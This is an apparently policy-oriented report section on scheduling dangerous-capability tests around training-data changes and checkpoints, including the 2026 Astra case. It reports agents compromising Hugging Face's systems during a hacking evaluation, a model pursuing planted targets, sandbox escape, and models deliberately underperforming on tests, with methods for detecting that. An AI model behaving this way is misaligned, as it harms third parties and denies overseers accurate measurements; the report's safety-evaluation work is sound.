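Suppose a company pretrains a model on 20 trillion tokens, of which 0.05%, or 10 billion, concern a hazardous part of virology. It tests the model, then mid-trains it on 300 billion tokens, of which 2%, or 6 billion, concern the same subject. Mid-training increases the total amount of text by only 1.5%, but it increases the text on this subject by 60%, so added exposure is 0.6. Concentration is 40, because the subject's share of the mid-training data is 40 times its share of the pretraining data. If the company had set limits of 0.25 for added exposure and 5 for concentration, either result would require a new test.

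Both ratios are needed because a small amount of text can have a different effect when concentrated than when spread thinly. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies, described earlier, models learned facts only when those facts were frequent enough in the mixture. Counting exposure since the last test also stops a company from avoiding the limit by splitting one large addition into several small ones.

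Ratios do not work for a subject that was previously absent, because any addition would be an infinite increase, so the company would need an absolute limit. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to retrain their filtered models. That figure is one reference point, but a poor guide to a safe limit, because their models were small and a model might learn more per token from the best data. Loosening a filter would count as adding all the text that the filter would have removed.

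Synthetic text needs its own rule, because a model can learn a fact from a restatement that uses far fewer tokens than the original. The developer would count tokens and, as far as it could, how often hazardous facts or procedures appeared. It would also record which model wrote the text and from what source material. If that model was stronger in a hazardous domain than the one being trained, or came from another company and had no comparable test results, the developer would test the new model after training even if the token count was small.

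Reinforcement learning also needs separate treatment, because a count of text does not measure how much a model has practiced in training environments. These are simulated settings, such as a computer network or a set of software tools. The log would group environments by the skills they exercise and record the amount of training in each group. Adding a new group of environments for finding software flaws would require a test, as would a large increase in practice in an existing group.

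The company would know most of this before training began, which is the main advantage over the other triggers. Because it chooses the mixture in advance, it could calculate the ratios, reserve time for a test at the right point and prevent the phase from continuing without one. With a capability trigger, staff learn of a jump only from the test results. When a limit required a test, staff would first run a short automated one for the affected domain and order a full assessment only if the score had risen materially.

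Choosing good limits is harder than calculating the ratios. A company could base them on pairs of small models trained with and without a new source, but this comparison can understate what a large model will learn. It would be safer to set limits according to how close the current model is to a capability threshold. A company might allow exposure to double before testing a model far below the threshold, but test one close to it after an increase of only 10%.

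### Where a data trigger would fail

Companies treat their data mixtures as trade secrets, so outsiders could not easily check whether a company had followed the rule. The AI Act requires a public summary of training content, but listing the main sources would not reveal a small change in one hazardous domain. Publishing the mixture ratios could also help a malicious reader work out which models had learned the most about weapons.

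Confidential review is a better answer. A reviewer could examine the log, confirm that every crossed limit had led to a test, and check random samples of the training text for sources the company had left out of the log. Anthropic already plans to have a third party check roughly once a year whether it has followed its own procedures, and to share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Its policy also provides for outside reviewers who receive reports with almost nothing removed, though it requires their review only in limited circumstances. Adding the data log to these checks would not require publishing the mixture.

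Classifier errors are also a problem, especially for rare subjects. Suppose 0.05% of documents are hazardous, and a classifier flags 95% of those along with 1% of harmless documents. It flags about 1.05% of the collection, and fewer than one in twenty of the flagged documents are hazardous. If the hazardous share doubles to 0.1%, the flagged share rises only to about 1.09%, so a company that watched the raw count of flagged documents would miss the change.

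It could correct for the errors with the formula

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

where *h* is the proportion of hazardous documents that the classifier flags and *f* is the proportion of harmless ones. But the correction is fragile. If a new source raises *f* from 1% to 1.1% and the company doesn't notice, the estimated share triples from 0.05% to about 0.16%, although the true share has not changed.

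Checking a sample of the flagged documents works better. In a sample of 2,000, reviewers would find about 91 hazardous documents before the doubling and about 174 after it, a difference much larger than chance would produce. The reviewers would have to recognize hazardous text reliably, which proved difficult in Anthropic's filtering experiment. A company could rely less on such judgments by requiring a test whenever it adds a large new source in a relevant field, such as a licensed collection of microbiology journals, regardless of what the classifier finds.

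A more serious limitation is that models can learn dangerous skills from harmless data. Moonshot removed security material from its new model's training, yet the model was still very capable at hacking, so a trigger based on the amount of security text would have missed most of that gain. OpenAI reported that Astra's advances in hacking likewise came alongside advances in programming. Counting all programming data as hazardous would not solve this, because developers change that data so often that the trigger would be active almost all the time. For hacking, it makes more sense to run automated capability tests on every major version. A data trigger is more useful for biology and other areas that depend on uncommon knowledge.

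A model can also become dangerous without any hazardous data being added to its training. It may have learned the relevant facts in pretraining but planned too poorly to use them until reinforcement learning made it better at long tasks. The data log would show only more training on ordinary tasks. A capability test that included whole tasks would be more likely to detect the change, and testing at fixed intervals would limit how long it went unnoticed.

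The remaining objection is that a company would face too many alarms. If it watched ten domains and made 20 notable data changes a year, a false-alarm rate of 2% per domain per change would produce about four false alarms a year. Following each one with a month-long full assessment would take four months in total, a heavy burden, while using two-day automated tests instead would take eight days. The company would still need to keep the list of domains short, because each new one adds false alarms.

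## Testing checkpoints during training

Testing a model before and after a change in its training data usually means testing it before training is finished. Halfway through pretraining, a model may respond to a question by writing three more questions, because it has only learned to continue text. It also can't use tools, and its weights still change with every batch. The developer therefore saves a checkpoint, finishes training that copy quickly and roughly, and tests it while the main run continues.

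### From a saved checkpoint to a test result

Saving a checkpoint is inexpensive, and developers already do it often so they can resume training after a hardware failure. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and several times that with the records the training software needs to resume. Security is a bigger concern, because a thief could use any of the copies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints among the protections the company added for that model. But a developer that keeps too few checkpoints can't go back later to find out when an ability appeared.

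The next step is to train a copy of the checkpoint a little further, as a short branch, while lowering the learning rate towards zero. The learning rate is high for most of pretraining, so each batch changes the weights a lot and the model performs worse than it could with what it has learned. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle, and scores usually rise. Training the branch on the current data mixture shows what the model has learned so far, while training it on the mixture planned for the next phase previews what that phase will add. The preview can miss facts that a model learns only after many exposures, because a short branch repeats them too few times.

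The developer then fine-tunes the copy to follow instructions and use tools, without training it to refuse harmful requests. A few thousand examples can teach a model to answer in the expected form but won't bring out everything it could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a more determined attempt, fine-tuning gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with reinforcement learning and web browsing on tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level in both areas. This is useful evidence about one finished model, but few companies would put the same effort into every checkpoint.

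Automated tests come next. They consist of multiple-choice questions, short laboratory-planning problems, and hacking exercises that a computer can score. They can run overnight, but they miss subjects that nobody wrote questions for and any ability that shows only over days of work with a human partner.

Finally, the developer sends unusual results to a full evaluation, with experts and weeks of elicitation. A result counts as unusual if the score is well above a forecast from earlier checkpoints, which catches jumps, or if it reaches a fixed level. The second rule is needed because a score can climb steadily to a threshold without departing from its trend. If the developer compares ten domains at ten checkpoints and flags any score more than two standard deviations above forecast, it should expect about two false alarms per run. Repeating the test on a neighboring checkpoint would remove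 most of those before the full evaluation.

An illustrative budget shows where the computing goes. Suppose the main run lasts 90 days and covers 20 trillion tokens.

| Step | Amount | Share of the main run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Branch with falling learning rate | 100 billion tokens | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 billion tokens | 0.01% |
| Automated tests | 5,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each | Less than 0.001% |

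The tests use so little compute partly because generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. Ten such checkpoints would use about 5% of the run's compute, or four and a half days of the whole cluster's time, nearly all of it on the branches. A company could save compute by using much shorter branches at most checkpoints and a long one only where it expects a change. A single branch with fine-tuning also stays within the 1% limit on further work in Anthropic's first policy, so it measures something close to what that policy covered.

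The budget also leaves out the time it takes to get a result. On a separate cluster a tenth the size, one 100-billion-token branch would take four and a half days, during which the main run would advance by 5%. If the phase that worries the developer spans only that 5%, the result would arrive as the phase ends.

### How far a score moves by chance

Scores vary from one checkpoint to the next even when the data stays the same. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The checkpoints they studied included the last 30 from each open OLMo 2 model, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints.

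If that variation is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 0.4 points, and two single checkpoints would need to differ by about 1.2 points to be distinguishable from noise. Averaging five checkpoints on each side would lower that threshold to about 0.5 points if their errors were independent. Neighboring checkpoints share almost all their training, so the real threshold is probably higher. Still, Heineman and colleagues found that averaging consistently improved predictions from small models to large ones.

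A company that trains its largest model only once can't repeat the run to see how much of a score was due to chance. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different random starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). So a developer can estimate the noise in a benchmark from checkpoints it already has. Checkpoints from one run would not reveal the rarer cases, described in the survey of emergent abilities, in which runs with different random seeds split into two groups.

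Low noise alone doesn't make a benchmark useful, since a test on which every model scores the same has none. Heineman and colleagues therefore compare two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over a group of models of similar compute

noise = standard deviation of a model's last *n* checkpoints / its mean score

The signal-to-noise ratio was tested on models trained on 25 different datasets, by measuring how often small models (60 to 750 million parameters) ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation across benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted agreement well. The ratio is a reasonable guide to which test results a developer can trust when using short branches to judge how a new dataset will affect a large model.

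Heineman and colleagues also recommend scoring the probability a model gives to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, and dropping noisy subtasks. Scoring probabilities suits dangerous-capability tests because the probabilities can change before the model gets anything right. Dropping subtasks is riskier, since a noisy subtask may test the one step that new data would teach the model.

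Scores are likely to be noisier on the tests that matter most. The internal hacking test OpenAI built for Astra had 20 software flaws, so each one was worth 5 percentage points. If a model had an even chance of success on each flaw, its score on a single pass would vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Repeated attempts would reduce this variation, but they cannot make up for having only 20 flaws.

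### Fine-tuning to see an ability early

Early warning is hardest when a checkpoint scores no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a weak model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, meaning earlier in training, and that more fine-tuning data moves it earlier still. By measuring how far it moves with different amounts of data, one can estimate from these weak models when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

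They described a model's score with a flat line that turns upward:

score = b + a·max(L\* − L, 0)

where L is the model's pretraining loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the slope, and L\* is the loss at which the ability appears. L\* depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

L\*(D) = c + k·(log D)^γ

They fitted all the constants together, then set D to the small number of examples a prompt normally contains. This forecasts where an ordinary prompted model will start to succeed.

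Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a set of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which performed at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Checkpoints from a single run were enough because models of different sizes performed alike at the same loss, even after fine-tuning. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss.

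They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method worked.

| Task | Compute by which the forecast ran ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 4.3x |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9x |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3x |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9x |

A lead of 4.3x would just cover a 4x testing interval, but a lead of 1.9x would not cover even a 2x interval. The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous, because in the earlier illustration of effective compute, a fall in loss from 2.5 to 2.4 was equivalent to using between 2.4x and 3.4x as much compute. A forecast that counts as a success could therefore still be wrong by much of a testing interval. Many of the errors were well below 0.1, but a company with a 1.5x margin would need errors that small.

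In one experiment, Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. They measured the loss of both on the same held-out web pages and found that the second version began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss. Their method predicted this order from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. This result comes closest to the warning a developer needs, that a new body of text will bring an ability forward. However, it rests on one pair of datasets and one task, and the forecast used checkpoints already trained on the new text. A curve fitted before a mixture change describes only the old mixture, so the developer would have to refit it on short training branches that use the new one.

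Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted success at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but the series had no larger model on which to test the prediction. They warned that the approach might not transfer to models trained by imitating other models, and that fine-tuning might work less well for agent tasks, which combine many skills. Dangerous hacking is one such task. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already had. The distinction matters less to a developer worried about theft, because a thief can also fine-tune the model.

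These models are tiny by current standards, and none of the four tasks is hazardous. Heineman and colleagues also used ordinary benchmarks. There seems to be no published study that tracks a hazardous capability across the checkpoints of one large run and compares the results with changes in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues compared finished models trained with and without biology text, and Wallace and colleagues raised one finished model's hazardous capabilities as far as they could. Someone could combine the two designs on an open model with published checkpoints and a known data schedule, using a proxy such as WMDP. The main difficulty is that fine-tuning for hazardous tasks, done properly, produces a hazardous model at every checkpoint.

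### Placing tests around a mixture change

Suppose a run spends the last 5% of its compute on a new data mixture. During that phase, training compute grows from 95% of the total to 100%, a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. That growth alone would not trigger a test under any compute multiple the companies have used. A phase would have to use half of the run's compute to contain a full doubling, and three-quarters to contain a 4x increase. A 4x mark could still fall inside the final 5% if earlier growth had nearly reached it, but the chance is only about 4% if the mark's position is random on a log scale.

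A company could instead test at even intervals, say at every fifth of the run. The last interval would then contain three parts of the old mixture and one part of the new one. Imagine these scores on an automated virology test:

| Checkpoint tested | Score |
|---|---|
| 80% of the run | 40% |
| 95% of the run, as saved | 42% |
| 95% of the run, after a short branch on the old mixture | 46% |
| End of the run, after the new mixture | 55% |

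With evenly spaced tests, the company sees only the first and last rows. The model gained 15 points while compute grew by 1.25x, which could reflect a slightly fast trend or a sudden change near the end. Tests just before and after the switch show that 13 of the 15 points arrived in the final 5%.

The final phase changes the data and lowers the learning rate at once, and the third row separates the two effects. Lowering the learning rate on the old data adds 4 points here. That leaves about 9 points for the new mixture, minus perhaps half a point that another 5% of the old data would have added. Under the old mixture, the model gained 2 points for each 1.19x increase in compute. At that rate, gaining 9 points would have taken about 2.2x the compute, more than the 1.5x margin in Anthropic's first policy. All these scores should come from copies fine-tuned in the same way, since otherwise part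 of the difference would come from the fine-tuning.

A test at the end of the phase finds the jump only after it has happened. If the company also tests about a fifth of the way into the new mixture, it can stop before the model has seen the rest. A preview branch, run before the switch, gives an even earlier warning, but it misses the repetitions already described. The company would have to start the branch well before the 95% mark to have the results in time.

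A few evenly spaced tests are still useful. A developer knows when it changes the data mixture, but it doesn't know when a model trained on steady data will become skilled enough for several abilities to start working together. Evenly spaced tests guard against missing that point, and they provide the trend needed to interpret the paired tests.

### Which snapshots companies test

Companies test intermediate versions of their models but publish little about it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) ran evaluations throughout training to learn how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk developed. It tested several snapshots that had undergone broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without safeguards, and the final release candidate. The helpful-only snapshots matter most here because refusals don't hide what they can do.

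Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, mentions snapshots from various points in training but gives results from the final ones unless it notes otherwise. Outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. These categories describe kinds of post-training, so they don't show which pretraining data a snapshot was trained on. The model's training data included public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models, so Anthropic could have scheduled tests around many data choices.

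Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. This was its first such review before an internal deployment. Anthropic later decided against general release, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". OpenAI now requires alignment evaluations before staff can use Astra models as coding agents, followed by an initial period of restricted use. It is sensible to hold these reviews when internal use begins, but they chiefly examine how a model behaves and would not by themselves measure what it had learned from a change in training data.

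Google applies its risk process, as appropriate, to "various checkpoints or versions of a model". None of these accounts from the three companies describes a pair of tests run immediately before and after a change in the pretraining mixture. The companies may run such tests without saying so, since any team choosing a mixture wants to know how it affects performance in mathematics and code. Adding an automated biology test to the same branch would take almost no extra effort.

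### The Astra case

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. This is the clearest recent example of a developer acting on tests of an unfinished model. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

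Confirmation took until September 1. By then, according to OpenAI, experts had seen Astra escape a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer after the browser opened a single file. Astra had also combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first determination.

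On August 18, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It gave three reasons: the evidence about Astra, rapid progress in its internal research, and a separate security incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved in that incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but in its September account it said that the pause followed the incident and was a way to harden the training infrastructure. So the capability tests alone do not explain the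 pause. The large run restarted on August 28, once new security requirements were in place.

Testing before release helped. A company that tested only the release candidate, in the last days before launch, would have used the model internally for longer under weaker controls and had less time to prepare. However, OpenAI's announcements include no scores from earlier Astra checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell whether the ability grew over months or appeared between two checkpoints.

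OpenAI did not attribute Astra's hacking ability to training data. It did list the composition of the pretraining data among the sources of Astra's better alignment, which suggests the company studies the effects of training data, but alignment concerns the model's behavior rather than its skill.

Testing checkpoints also requires isolated environments and monitoring, as the Hugging Face incident shows. The agents were taking a hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, when they compromised the outside company's systems. OpenAI later built a simulation with tempting targets around the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Partly trained checkpoints without safety training may behave more like Sol, and testing ten of them per run would create ten more opportunities for an escape. OpenAI estimates that monitoring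 adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the activity it watches. That is trivial on the illustrative budget above, but setting up secure environments takes significant engineering work. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard.

### Underestimates, hidden ability and later training

A quickly fine-tuned checkpoint will almost always score lower than the finished model. A developer can estimate the gap from its previous model. If a quickly fine-tuned checkpoint of that model scored 40% and the released version scored 65%, full post-training added 25 points, so the developer should expect a new checkpoint that scores 50% to reach 75%. This correction becomes too small when post-training methods improve, so the developer should increase it if it plans to use new ones. The correction doesn't work on a test where the checkpoint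 scores at chance. Snell and colleagues' method works better in that case, though it is still limited.

A model may also score low on purpose if it recognizes a test, and the developer would mistake this for a lack of ability. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers instructed it to, although this doesn't show that it does so unprompted. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this problem. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partially trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search them for refusals, deliberate errors or signs that the model had considered either. The check depends on the model revealing its intentions in writing. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would underperform regularly and never mention it, but thezvi doubts that this will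 remain true.

Testing checkpoints can help reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming. A model early in pretraining has had little practice at reasoning about how people will grade it, so it may be less likely than the final version to underperform deliberately. If scores on a hacking test fell between two checkpoints while programming scores rose, testers would have a reason to look for deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning that rewards success on similar tasks should also make it harder for a model to hold back, though this might fail if the model can also hold back during fine-tuning.

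The strongest objection to testing during pretraining is that a model may gain most of its dangerous capabilities later. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, more than an eightfold increase in the odds. The report gives no cause, so the rise can't simply be credited to post-training. However, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro gained a lot of hacking ability after substantially more post-training, which supports the objection. A clean result at the end of pretraining therefore doesn't show that the model will be safe when it finishes reinforcement learning months later.

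Checkpoint tests therefore have to continue through post-training, where they take less work. A model in reinforcement learning already follows instructions and uses tools, so testers can often skip the branch and much of the fine-tuning. Paired tests fit naturally before and after the developer adds a new group of training environments. These later checkpoints will probably give more useful warning for hacking, but the earlier ones around a change in the data mixture remain important for specialist biology.
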